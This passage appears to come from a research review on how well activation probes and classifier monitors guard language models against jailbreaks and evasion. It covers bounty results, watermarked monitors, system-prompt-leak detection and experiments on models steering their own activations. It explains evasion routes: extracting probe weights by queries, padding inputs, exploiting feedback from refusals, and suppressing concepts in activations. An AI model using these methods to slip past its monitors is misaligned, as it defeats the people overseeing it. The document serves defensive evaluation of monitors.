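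Of the two designs, the one with more false alarms would therefore be the better first screen for short requests, and would send only about 2% of ordinary ones to Flash. But it would also send 44% of harmless long inputs, many of them close to a million tokens long, which would remove much of the saving. A developer could use different screens for short and long inputs, as long as attackers couldn't add padding to get the more lenient one.

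### The limits on the attacker

Of Pierazzi's four constraints, the test most clearly defines the available transformations. The attacker can write anything in a prompt, including a very long one, and can spread a request over several turns, but can't change the activations directly. This fits a user typing into a chat window, but leaves out images and audio.

A judge checks that the rewritten requests keep their original meaning, but Kramár's group describes no similar check for the existing jailbreaks. Some of those may have garbled a request so badly that the model couldn't have given a useful answer, in which case the probe's failure to flag it would do no harm.

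The rewriter's instructions ask for a natural story, but the test doesn't measure whether a person would find the results plausible. Flash's 20.65% miss rate is a partial substitute, since it measures how often the rewrites got past a language model that was looking for attacks. For a cascade, the share of rewrites that evaded both monitors would be more useful, but the paper doesn't give it.

The group doesn't test robustness to preprocessing either. This probably matters little for the rewritten requests, because fluent prose should survive any cleaning that leaves ordinary messages readable. It could matter more for existing jailbreaks that rely on strange strings of characters.

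The most important thing missing from the final test is feedback from the monitor, which isn't one of the four constraints. The group calls the rewritten set "adaptive red teaming", yet each rewrite is a single attempt that doesn't respond to the probe under test. Some feedback may have entered indirectly, because AlphaEvolve tuned the rewriter's instructions to succeed against a monitor, but an attacker could learn much more by querying the deployed system.

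Kramár's group writes that its techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks", and cites work arguing that doing so may be impossible. The evidence supports this pessimism, since even without feedback from the selected probe, a rewriter got about two in five requests past it. The group presents its probes as one layer of defence, to combine with measures that act on users as well as on single requests. Such measures could matter a great deal, because an attacker who relies on repeated fresh attempts will usually trigger some flags before an attempt succeeds.

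## Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers, tested by people who need a usable answer

In Google's test, a language model rewrote the requests and an automatic judge checked the answers. Anthropic instead paid people to get past its classifiers, but only if the answers they got had enough harmful detail. Cunningham and colleagues ran this test on four successive systems that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The fourth includes a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

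The probe scores every conversation while the model writes its reply. If the score goes above a first threshold, a text classifier fine-tuned from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 also reads the conversation, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 · probe score + 0.45 · classifier score

During a month of shadow deployment, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. An attacker can get past this system by keeping either the probe's score below the first threshold or the combined score below the final one. Lowering the probe's score helps with both. Suppose the first threshold is −4, the final threshold is 0, and the classifier scores a conversation at 3, enough for a refusal on its own. If the probe's score is −3, the combined score is −0.3 and the reply goes through.

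### Training a probe to score an unfinished reply

Unlike Google's probes, which read only the request, Anthropic's probe also reads the reply, so the system can stop the model partway through. This makes training harder, because each training conversation has one label for the whole exchange, and harmful exchanges often start harmlessly. If the same opening leads to harm in one conversation but not in another, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the opening.

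Cunningham's group made two changes. They averaged the probe's scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token couldn't trigger a flag. They then weighted the training error at each token by the averaged score z at that token:

weight of token t = exp(zₜ) / Σ exp(zₛ)

Suppose a harmful exchange has 90 opening tokens that score −4 and 10 later ones that score 4. The later tokens get 99.7% of the weight, so the probe is barely penalized for scoring the opening as harmless. Its training log loss is 0.03, compared with 3.6 if every token had equal weight. In a harmless exchange where 99 tokens score −4 and one scores 4, the false alarm gets 97% of the weight and the loss is 3.9, compared with 0.06 under equal weighting. Penalizing false alarms this heavily makes sense when a single flag can stop a reply.

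The group first tried this on Claude Sonnet 4, with a probe that read all the layers at once. They tested it on about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier human attackers, at a threshold that flagged 0.1% of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe did almost as well as the Haiku classifier and better than a text classifier a third of that size, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The group counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it at any point, even if the attacker had already received something harmful, so the true success rate may be higher.

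### Why the probe and the text classifier make different mistakes

On the stored attacks, averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone or averaging the scores of the two text classifiers. The probe's ranking of the attacks by harmfulness differed more from the Haiku classifier's than the two text classifiers' rankings differed from each other.

A likely reason for this is that the probe and the text classifiers read different things. The training data doesn't explain it, because all three learned from the same kind of conversations. A text classifier is a separate language model that has to interpret the exchange itself, and two such models may misread the same disguise. The probe reads the activations of the model that is answering. To help, that model has to infer what the user wants, so its activations may contain information that a smaller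 model misses. Cunningham's group didn't test this explanation.

Combining two monitors can help a lot if they make different mistakes. If each misses 10% of attacks and the system blocks anything that either one flags, 1% of attacks get through when the mistakes are independent and 10% when they are identical. But mistakes that look independent on stored attacks may not stay independent once attackers try to evade both monitors. The people who produced the stored attacks were presumably trying to fool text classifiers, which would make the probe look better by comparison.

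### What participants had to achieve

Sharma, Tong and colleagues designed the test for an earlier system that had no probe (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). Participants can only send messages to the guarded model and read its replies. They have to find one strategy that gets answers to a whole set of harmful questions, ten in Sharma's test and eight in Cunningham's.

To grade participants' answers, Anthropic collects answers to the same questions from a model without safeguards. A language model turns these into a rubric listing the key details for each question. A participant's answer passes if it scores at least half as high on the rubric as an answer from a model without safeguards. Participants can word their requests however they like, so in Pierazzi's terms the attack has to preserve the usefulness of the answer rather than the meaning of the request.

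Requiring one strategy to work on every question models a non-expert attacker who needs help with many steps and can't tell whether an answer is right. Sharma's group gives the example of an attacker with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps is 0.6%. Someone who needs only one answer has a much easier task. Real attackers can also combine strategies. In Sharma's test, no single report got answers as detailed as an unguarded model's to more than five of the ten questions, but one participant reached six across several reports.

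Grading the answers matters because people often change what they are asking for when they try to get past a classifier. Sharma's group gave a sample of the participants' prompts to a model with no safety training, and only about 16% of the prompts got an answer that passed. The group suspects that participants had changed the meaning of their questions to avoid the classifiers.

The highest-scoring reports in Sharma's test mostly came from participants exploiting the rubric, either with very long answers that happened to include enough of the listed details or with innocent questions whose answers overlapped with it. The group believes that the scores greatly overstated how useful many of these answers were. The test may also have understated what participants could achieve, because they earned the full reward for an answer at half the unguarded score and had little reason to look for anything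 better. Cunningham's group later added a bonus for answers that reached 75%.

### Results for the four systems

Cunningham's group calls a strategy a high-risk vulnerability if it gets passing answers to more than five of the eight questions. The oldest system used one classifier for the request and another for the reply, and attackers found ways to make the request and the reply each look harmless on its own. The second system used a single "exchange" classifier that reads the reply together with the request. The third added a smaller exchange classifier as a low-compute first screen, and the fourth replaced that screen with the probe.

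| System | Model it guarded | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries by attackers | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in a cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
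| Probe, then probe and text classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The oldest system refused the most ordinary traffic and still had the most vulnerabilities, so the later systems didn't do better just by being stricter. But the counts are too small to rank the later systems. If each query had the same small chance of uncovering a vulnerability in either of the last two systems, a result at least this favourable to the probe system would occur about half the time. Even if the probe system were no better than the oldest one, a result at least this good would occur about 15% of the time. The probe system also refused more ordinary traffic than the text cascade, which could explain part of any real difference between them.

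Anthropic also changed the test for the last two systems. It raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the questions, and gave participants the old questions and their rubrics to practise on. These changes probably made the attackers more effective, in which case the later systems improved by more than the rates suggest.

Four of the strategies against the oldest system, and one against the exchange classifier, got passing answers to all eight questions. No participant did this against the probe system. None fully broke the text cascade either, by the stricter standard that answers be as detailed as an unguarded model's. But experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the text cascade, using a lot of effort and automated tools. This is strong evidence that a bounty can miss jailbreaks that a better-equipped attacker would find. The published figures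 for the probe system come from the same kind of bounty, so they don't rule out universal jailbreaks for that system.

### Human effort as a measure of robustness

Participants attacked the probe system for an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took the participant who found it 30 hours. These figures are rough estimates, though hours are a natural unit for comparing defences. Sharma's group counted the time windows in which each participant used the system, then adjusted the total using participants' own reports of their hours. They estimated 4,720 hours for the first test, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

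Cunningham's group measured participants' working time from logs, in five-minute windows. This method leaves out planning away from the keyboard and counts the time a script runs overnight as time worked. The 198,000 attempts average about 114 an hour, so at least some participants probably used scripts.

Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours is also weaker evidence than it may seem. If people like these participants found one every 580 hours on average, they would have a 5% chance of finding none in 1,736 hours. Ten people working full-time would put in 580 hours in about a week and a half.

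A more basic problem is that a jailbreak has to be discovered only once. One that takes 30 hours to find may take minutes to copy if its discoverer publishes it. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks of its later model Claude Fable 5 handles this better because it has separate scores for how hard a technique is to obtain and how much work it takes to use. Two other scores cover how much the technique adds to an attacker's abilities and how many tasks it works on.

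The scale measures how much an attacker gains over the tools they already have, while the bounty compares the model's answers with those it gives without safeguards. The two measures can give very different results. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Amazon researchers got past the model's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same ones. The bounty's standard could count such answers as a complete success, even though the attacker would have gained almost nothing.

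Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that governments, outside organisations and its own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

### What a disguise costs the attacker

Disguising a request can also make the answer worse. Cunningham's group measured this on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four answer choices each. Claude Opus 4 got 74.2% right without a disguise, but only 32.3% and 49% under two disguises that attackers had used against the oldest system.

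Nikolić's group defines this loss, the jailbreak tax, as

tax = (A₀ − A₁) / A₀

where A₀ is the unguarded model's accuracy and A₁ is its accuracy on the questions it answers after the jailbreak. By this formula, the two disguises cost Opus 4 about 56% and 34%. The real loss is probably larger, because random guessing scores 25%. If the model guesses whenever it doesn't know, it knew about 66% of the answers without a disguise but only 10% and 32% with one. That would make the losses 85% and 51%.

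Successful jailbreaks vary greatly in how much they weaken the model. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between how often a jailbreak works and how much it degrades the model's answers, so an attacker doesn't necessarily have to accept worse answers to get a more reliable attack.

Nikolić's group also found that jailbreaks reduced accuracy about as much in the largest Llama 3.1 model as in smaller ones. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) got a different result with newer models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They tested five Claude models on five sets of science questions, mostly about biology, using 28 jailbreaks, most of them from people who had attacked deployed safeguards. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%.

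The two studies used different kinds of attack, which may explain part of the disagreement. In Nikolić's study, the attacks that reduced answer quality most had a language model rewrite the prompt, which can lose or distort part of the question. Zhu's group inserted each question into a fixed template, and 19 of the 28 jailbreaks also encoded it. A more capable model can decode text that a weaker one can't, but no model can recover information that the rewriting removed. As models improve, the loss of answer quality from rewriting, the method in Google's test, may therefore shrink more slowly than the loss from encoding.

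Averages are also the wrong measure of how much accuracy a model loses when jailbroken. If nine jailbreaks reduce accuracy by 60% and a tenth reduces it by 2%, the average is 54%, but an attacker who knows all ten will use the tenth. The strongest attack Zhu's group tried got 92–100% of harmful queries past Anthropic's deployed classifier while reducing the models' accuracy by less than 5%. The group recommends that developers not rely on the accuracy lost to jailbreaks when they argue that a model is safe, and I see no good evidence against that recommendation.

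That recommendation is sound even when an attack makes the model perform worse, because a weakened strong model can still be better than an intact older one. With the jailbreaks applied, Opus 4.6 at maximum effort beat an unattacked Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all five sets of questions.

The loss of accuracy does give some protection against attackers who don't have the best techniques. Some of the other jailbreaks that often got past the classifier reduced the model's accuracy by about a third, and most of the 28 rarely got past it. The loss also seems to be larger on harder work. Averaged over all the models, it was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on a test that mostly requires recalling facts. In a preliminary experiment on an agentic task, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training by an average of 40%. However, all of the main results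 come from harmless multiple-choice questions, and jailbreaks could reduce the quality of a long set of instructions by more or less than they reduced accuracy on those questions.

Disguises can make a model's answers worse, and a developer who counts that as protection risks counting it twice. An answer already fails in the bounty if it scores less than half as well as an unguarded model's, so the bounty's results include the effect of the most damaging disguises.

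### Separating the probe from the rest of the system

The bounty tests the whole system, so it can uncover problems that a test of the probe alone would miss. In Sharma's test, a software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply, which made it seem that one participant had found a universal jailbreak.

The results are weak evidence about the probe itself. Between the third and fourth systems, Anthropic changed the first screen, added the probe's score to the final decision and switched to guarding a different model. Any of these changes could have affected the number of vulnerabilities. The model also refuses some requests that the classifiers miss, because of its own safety training.

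Anthropic claims in its public summary of the system that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its outputs. This may be true, but the bounty doesn't test it. The test on stored exchanges measured the probe alone, but nobody in it was trying to evade the probe. The losses on GPQA Diamond came from disguises aimed at text classifiers, so they don't show how much an attacker would lose by lowering a probe's score.

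Anthropic could run the same bounty with the probe switched off for half of the participants, and record the probe and text-classifier scores for every answer that passes. If the successful attacks mostly had low probe scores and high text-classifier scores, the probe would be the weaker part. Comparing rubric scores across different probe scores would also show whether evading the probe makes the answers worse.

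## What an attacker knows about the monitor

The people who attacked Anthropic's classifiers didn't have the probe's weights, but they could see which of their messages were refused. Other attackers might have the weights but get no feedback. A taxonomy of attacks on AI systems from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, therefore lists an attacker's knowledge and capabilities separately. Slides by Vassilev classify query access as a capability.

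Researchers often use one label for both what an attacker knows and what access it has, but the labels don't have fixed meanings, so a test report that says only "no-box" is ambiguous. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), a no-box attacker has no knowledge of the system and no direct access to it. In *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026), a no-box attacker knows everything about the monitor except one secret and can send the model unlimited requests.

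### Kerckhoffs' principle

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures everything but the key. This matters because many people know how a system works and it is expensive to replace, while a key is short and its owner can change it quickly.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) advise machine learning researchers to assume that the attacker knows the defence completely. A defence that withstands such an attacker also withstands one who knows less, but the reverse doesn't hold. They allow a small secret if the defender can easily replace it and attackers can't extract it by querying the system. A fixed random vector added to a classifier's output doesn't qualify, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

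Kerckhoffs' principle covers only what the attacker knows. Carlini and colleagues also want testers to put reasonable limits on what the attacker can do. A test can therefore give the attacker the probe's weights but allow only text input.

An attacker who runs the same open model and can see an ordinary linear probe's scores can work out its weights. If the model's activation vectors have 4,096 numbers, the probe has 4,097 unknowns, counting the constant b. The attacker can compute the activations for any conversation, so 4,097 scores from sufficiently varied conversations are enough to solve for all of them. A provider that returns only a yes or no reveals less, but that can still be enough for evasion. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, proved that for a family of classifiers that includes linear ones, an attacker can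 find a nearly minimal evading change without working out the whole boundary, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features. Their proof assumes the attacker can submit any feature vector, which a user limited to text can't do.

Replacing the probe's weights doesn't help much either, because a new probe trained on similar data will find a similar direction. *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (2026) reports that refitting the monitor on the model's ordinary activations recovered little detection, even where the monitored model was itself the attacker.

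### A monitor with a secret key

Activation watermarking, the method that Aremu's group proposes, gives an activation monitor something closer to a real key. The key determines a random direction w at a chosen layer. The provider then fine-tunes the model so that its activations point towards w while it writes a harmful reply and away from w while it writes a harmless one, with a penalty for changing the model's output. At each token of the reply, the monitor computes the cosine similarity between the activation vector h and w:

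c = (h · w) / (‖h‖ ‖w‖)

It averages these values, giving later tokens more weight, and flags the reply if the average is above a threshold.

An ordinary probe finds a direction that the model already uses, so other people can find it too. Here the provider picks the direction at random. The cosine similarity between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so they are nearly perpendicular. An attacker who learns to avoid one such direction therefore learns little about avoiding another.

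Aremu and colleagues call an attack adaptive if the attacker queries some version of the monitor, possibly their own copy, and uses the resulting score or decision to create or choose the attack. Rewording a request after the model refuses it doesn't count, because the refusal comes from the model, not the monitor. Reading about the monitor and writing a cleverer prompt without querying any version of it doesn't count either. This definition is narrower than the usual one, which includes any use of knowledge about the defence.

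Their attacker knows the algorithm but can't query the deployed monitor. The attacker fine-tunes a substitute model with a different key, searches for prompts that get past the substitute, and sends them to the real system. What they call a "black-box" attacker could also query the deployed monitor.

The group tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with AutoDAN, an automated search for jailbreak prompts. The table shows the share of harmful replies that each monitor missed at a false positive rate of 1%.

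| Monitor | What it reads | Ordinary attack | Attack tuned on a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | Text | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard | Text | 88% | 79% |
| Probe without a key | Activations | 75% | 93% |
| Activation watermarking | Activations | 68% | 37% |

The probe without a key used the same training data and layers as the watermark. The attacker knew how this probe was trained but not its weights, which *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) calls a "translucent-box" attack. Tuning the attack on a separately trained probe raised the miss rate from 75% to 93%. This is good evidence that hiding a probe's weights gives little protection against an attacker who has the model and similar training data.

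The paper's headline result is that the watermark missed 37% of the tuned attacks, less than half the rate of the next-best monitor. But the watermark missed 68% of the ordinary attacks, so an attacker with a choice would use those. If the attacker picks the better of the two attacks for each monitor, the watermark misses 68% and the next-best monitor 88%, which is a much smaller improvement. Aremu's group says the watermark's miss rate dropped from 68% to 37% because evading one key doesn't carry over to another, but that would only explain why tuning didn't help the attacker, not why it made the attack less successful. The percentages cover only attacks that got a harmful reply, and tuning may have changed which attacks those were.

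The group also tried a stronger attacker who required each prompt to get past four substitutes with different keys. Of 1,000 candidates, 16 did, and 6 of those also got past a fifth key. The paper reports this as a 0.6% success rate. However, the attacker filters the prompts on their own computer, where a failure uses only computing time. The provider would see only the 16 surviving prompts, and about 38% of them would succeed (95% interval 18–61%). The group finds no evidence that tuning on more keys helps, but 16 prompts are too few to rule it out.

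The group makes no claims about attackers who can query the deployed monitor or who have full access to it. Full access matters because fine-tuning builds the secret direction into the model. Someone who stole the deployed weights could probably recover that direction by comparing average activations on harmful and harmless replies. The provider therefore has to protect the fine-tuned model as well as the key.

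Changing the key means fine-tuning again, which took about four hours on one graphics processor for this model. An earlier defence for image classifiers, described in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020), has the same drawback. The provider of a much larger model would have to fine-tune, retest and redeploy it for every new key. A provider could do this occasionally, but Kerckhoffs had in mind a key that could be replaced quickly.

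### When the attacker knows the probes

*The Model's Tell* (Zhang, Dong et al., 2026) reverses these assumptions in a stress test of LeakGauge, a monitor that detects attempts to make a model reveal its system prompt (the confidential instructions a developer gives it before the conversation). The attacker knows the monitor completely but can only add 20 tokens to the end of a request.

LeakGauge appends a fixed sentence to the conversation, such as a statement that the model will now give its system prompt, and a small classifier reads the probability the model assigns to each token of that sentence. It isn't an activation monitor in the strict sense, but its score does reflect the model's internal state. In an experiment that steered Llama-3.1-8B along a direction associated with leaks, the score and the amount leaked generally rose together.

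The stress test used the same model and two probes, each with its own sentence. An attack counted as a leak if the reply reproduced at least half of the system prompt. When both probes were running, the system blocked any request that either one flagged.

| Probes running | Probes the attacker knows | Attacks that leak before detection | Attacks that leak and evade detection | Share of leaks caught |
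|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | None | 46.9% | 10.2% | 78.2% |
| One | That one | 29.9% | 27.5% | 8.0% |
| Two | One of them | 29.9% | 0.7% | 97.6% |
| Two | Both | 24.0% | 5.9% | 75.5% |

An attacker who knew the monitor's only probe made that probe almost useless. Fewer attacks leaked anything when they also had to evade the probe, probably because the same 20 tokens had to both cause the leak and lower the probe's score. Even so, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 10.2% to 27.5%.

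Adding a second probe cut that 27.5% to 0.7% when the attacker didn't know about it and to 5.9% when the attacker did. Most of the benefit therefore didn't depend on secrecy and would survive a leak, which makes the result more useful to a developer if any extra false alarms are tolerable. Zhang's group gives no false positive rate for the stress test, but a system that blocks whenever either probe fires has at least as many false alarms as one probe alone. In a separate test, the first probe flagged 5.6% of harmless requests worded like extraction attempts.

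Zhang and colleagues caution that the experiment doesn't establish robustness against "unrestricted or repeatedly adaptive attackers". The 20-token limit comes from the test, not from any product, and a chat user can rewrite the whole request.

### What refusals and bans reveal

Neither experiment covers an attacker who lacks the monitor's weights but gets feedback from the deployed system. Most users of a commercial model are in this position. They may know the monitor's general design, since Cunningham and colleagues reported that Anthropic's system uses linear probes.

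The feedback can be informative. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*, the company identifies each classifier refusal as such and usually names the policy area, such as cyber or biology. A refusal can also arrive partway through a reply, which roughly indicates the passage that triggered it. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes delayed replies, errors, warning emails and blocked users. A delay may suggest that a first check found something suspicious, even if the reply then goes through.

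This feedback is also noisy. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a notice about extra checks doesn't by itself mean that the company has found a violation. After many risky requests, OpenAI may temporarily run the extra checks on everything an account sends, so an attacker can't easily tell whether the latest message or earlier ones caused a delay. Evaluators have the same problem, and a test on a fresh account may not show how the system treats a persistent attacker.

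Providers can limit what attackers learn about the monitor. *STACK* (2025) recommends that developers hide which part of a system blocked a request. Activation watermarking reveals even less, because the monitor only records violations for later review and shows the user no sign of detection. However, the attacker already has the harmful reply by the time anyone reviews it. Blocking a reply gives the attacker some feedback, so assuming no feedback is much more realistic for monitors that only log violations than for monitors that block.

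Providers can also limit how many queries an attacker makes. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) argues for counting flagged queries separately, because they can get an account throttled or suspended. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) says a few hundred are enough to alert a defender. The number of unflagged queries matters too. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) criticises earlier attacks that kept flags low by making millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones. Anthropic counts refused requests against a customer's rate limits and charges for refusals in some categories, including biology, to discourage large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards.

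The value of such limits depends heavily on how good the monitor already is. Suppose a provider blocks an account at its tenth flag, and each attempt has the same independent chance p of getting past the monitor. The chance that at least one attempt gets through first is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

If p is 1%, this is about 10%. If p is 42%, roughly the rate at which Google's selected probe missed rewritten requests, it is more than 99%. Unless the provider can link the two accounts, opening a new one also resets the count.

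Changing the monitor randomly between requests can help an attacker. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) recommends avoiding random defences where possible, because an attacker can repeat the same attempt. Suppose a prompt has a 37% chance of evading a randomly chosen key. If the provider drew a new key for every request, an attacker who sent the prompt five times would have a 90% chance of evading the monitor at least once. With a fixed key, repeating the prompt helps much less, because only the model's reply varies.

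### What a test should declare

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets a sensible minimum: the attacker knows the model's architecture and training method and can query it. Testers of an activation monitor should also state whether the attacker knows which layer the monitor reads and its training data, weights and threshold. If the developer keeps any of these secret, testers should state how long replacing it would take and what an attacker could learn about it from queries.

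The test should separately count queries to the model, to the attacker's own copy of the monitor and to the deployed monitor, and should split queries to the deployed monitor into flagged and unflagged. A tight cap on offline computation makes little sense, because the provider can't enforce it. The test should also specify what the attacker sees after each query (a score, a refusal, a delay or nothing) and how many flags lead to a ban.

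Developers who rely on keeping something about a monitor secret should test it twice with the same limits on what the attacker can send, once with an attacker who knows the secret and once with one who doesn't. For LeakGauge's second probe, the result was 5.9% when the attacker knew about the probe and 0.7% when the attacker didn't. A developer who publishes only the lower figure assumes that nobody will ever learn about the probe.

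## Models told what to think about while they write

In the tests described so far, the attacker changes what the model reads. A monitored model might also be able to alter its own activations to lower a monitor's score while still doing what the monitor is meant to catch. Researchers have begun with the simpler question of whether a model's activations change when a prompt tells it what to think about.

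### Copying a sentence while thinking about aquariums

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked Claude models to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In another version of the prompt, Lindsey told them not to think about the word. The models wrote the same sentence either way, so any difference in the activations over that sentence came from the prompt.

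To measure this, Lindsey took the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about aquariums" and subtracted the average of its activations for other words, which gave a direction for the concept. The cosine similarity between this direction and the activations at each copied token measures how strongly the model represents aquariums there, which is all that "thinking about" a word means in these experiments.

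Every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Even when told not to, most still represented it somewhat more strongly than unrelated words. The gap between the two instructions usually appeared in the second half of the layers. In newer models such as Claude Opus 4.1, the signal faded by the final layer, which determines the next word, so it had essentially no effect on what the model wrote. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as an instruction. But when the prompt only included a remark that the user often thinks about aquariums, or doesn't, the gap was much smaller or absent.

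Lindsey suggests a fairly simple mechanism. Attention already carries some information about earlier words to later positions, and an instruction may mark a word as more or less worth attending to. This wouldn't require the model to be aware of its own activations. A replication, *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs*, supports this explanation. It found the same effect in 14 open models with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters, with no clear trend by size.

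A prompt produced these activations, so they are in the reachable set, unlike those in most steering experiments. It is still unclear what else has to stay true when the activations change.

### Measuring control in 25 models

In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) turned the copying task into the Activation Controllability Benchmark. They tested 25 open models with 4 to 744 billion parameters on 50 neutral sentences and ten concrete concepts, such as bread and denim.

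They computed a concept's direction much as Lindsey did:

c = h(bread) − average of h(w) over 99 unrelated words w

Here h is the activation vector at the last token of the prompt "Tell me about bread", or of the same prompt with another word. At each copied token, with activation vector r, the strength of the concept is

p = r · c / ‖c‖

This is the score of a linear probe with weights c/‖c‖ and a constant of zero. The group averaged p over the copied sentence.

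To compare models, the group divided each change by the normal variation between sentences. This gives the sensitivity index d′:

d′ = (mean with the instruction − mean without it) / standard deviation without it

Suppose the bread score averages 200 without an instruction, with a standard deviation of 50. If the average rises to 700 when the model is told to think about bread, d′ is 10. If it rises to 210 when the model is told not to, d′ is 0.2. When scores are normally distributed, a monitor with a 1% false positive rate has its threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the uninstructed mean. If the instruction doesn't change the spread, the monitor flags 1% of sentences at a d′ of 0, half at 2.33 and 99% at 4.65.

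Five of the benchmark's six measures use d′ or a similar standardised difference. The sixth measures intensity with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts four requested levels in the right order.

| Measure | What the model has to do | Range across the 25 models |
|---|---|---|
| Engage | Raise the concept above its uninstructed level | 0.74 to 16.06 |
| Suppress | Push the concept below its uninstructed level | −0.35 to 1.45 |
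| Dial rank | Follow four requested intensities in order | 0.35 to 1.00 |
| Temporal control | Raise the concept only in a chosen part of the sentence | −0.22 to 6.77 |
| Coverage | Raise the concept on every type of word | −0.54 to 4.03 |
| Layer targeting | Raise the concept only at a chosen layer | −0.035 to 0.054 |

Most models could strengthen a concept in their activations and adjust its intensity. They could also return it to roughly its uninstructed level, but rarely pushed it lower. Only Gemma 4 31B had a Suppress value above 0.56. Even the small positive values may overstate the effect, because each model's result comes from the layer where suppression worked best.

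No model could confine a concept to a chosen layer. The models also failed when told to think about it only on punctuation or only on adjectives. They could strengthen the concept more reliably towards the end of a sentence than at the beginning or in the middle, but they were bad at starting or stopping at an exact point.

The group rescaled each measure to a value from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for no control, and combined the six values:

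S = 2 · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄ · p₅ · p₆)^(1/6) − 1

Scores ranged from 0.059 for GPT-OSS 120B to 0.538 for Llama 3.1 8B, one of the oldest and smallest models. Scores didn't track model size, and according to the group's post *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs*, the newest model scored lowest in five of the seven families. The reason is unclear, but the group suspects that newer models may exercise control in forms the benchmark doesn't detect. Control still seems to grow during ordinary training. In two Olmo models, the score rose from 0.09–0.23 early in training to about 0.4 in the finished models, although no stage of training was designed to increase it.

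The combined score is a poor guide to which models could evade a monitor. A model with a perfect score on Suppress and no control on the other five measures would score only 0.12. Gemma 4 31B, by far the best at pushing a concept below its uninstructed level, ranks 21st out of 25. A model with perfect scores on four measures and no control on Suppress or layer targeting would score 0.59. Llama 3.1 8B comes close to that, and its high score mostly reflects its ability to make a concept easier to detect.

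### Thinking about bread while solving a problem

Copying a sentence takes little effort, so Kowalski's group also had Gemma 3 27B factor polynomials while thinking about an unrelated concept. The 800 problems spanned five levels of difficulty. Without the instruction to think about a concept, the model's accuracy fell from 96% on the easiest level to 11% on the hardest. Adding the instruction made no measurable difference to accuracy at any level. The concept's signal stayed raised at most levels. It may have weakened slightly as the problems got harder, but the data were also consistent with no change.

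So one model could think about something unrelated with no measurable loss in performance. But the experiment tested only adding a concept, which resembles adding unused benign code to Android malware. To evade a misuse probe this way, a model would need to find a concept that moves its activations in the direction opposite to the probe's weights, and the group didn't look for one. In the polynomial experiment, the model also didn't have to stop representing anything it needed for the problem.

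### What the monitors caught

Kowalski and colleagues then tested four kinds of monitor on the copying task. The monitors read only the activations over the copied sentence, not those over the instruction. The group trained one linear probe per concept on separate text and set thresholds for a 1% false positive rate on sentences copied without an instruction.

In seven of the nine models tested, the probes flagged nearly every sentence that a model copied while told to think about the concept. They did worse on the two newest architectures. When the models were told not to think about the concept, the probes flagged only 5–21% of sentences, depending on the model.

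The other monitors gave similar results:

- The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates which words an activation makes a model more likely to write, now or later. In nine of 13 models, the concept was among its top ten words for 76–99% of sentences under the "think" instruction. Under the opposite instruction, the figure was below 10% in 11 of the 13.
- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Its confidence that the model was thinking about the concept stayed at or near its uninstructed level when the instruction was not to.
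- A natural language autoencoder describes activations in words. For Gemma 3 27B, it mentioned the concept in 32% of cases under the "think" instruction and in none of 500 under the opposite one.

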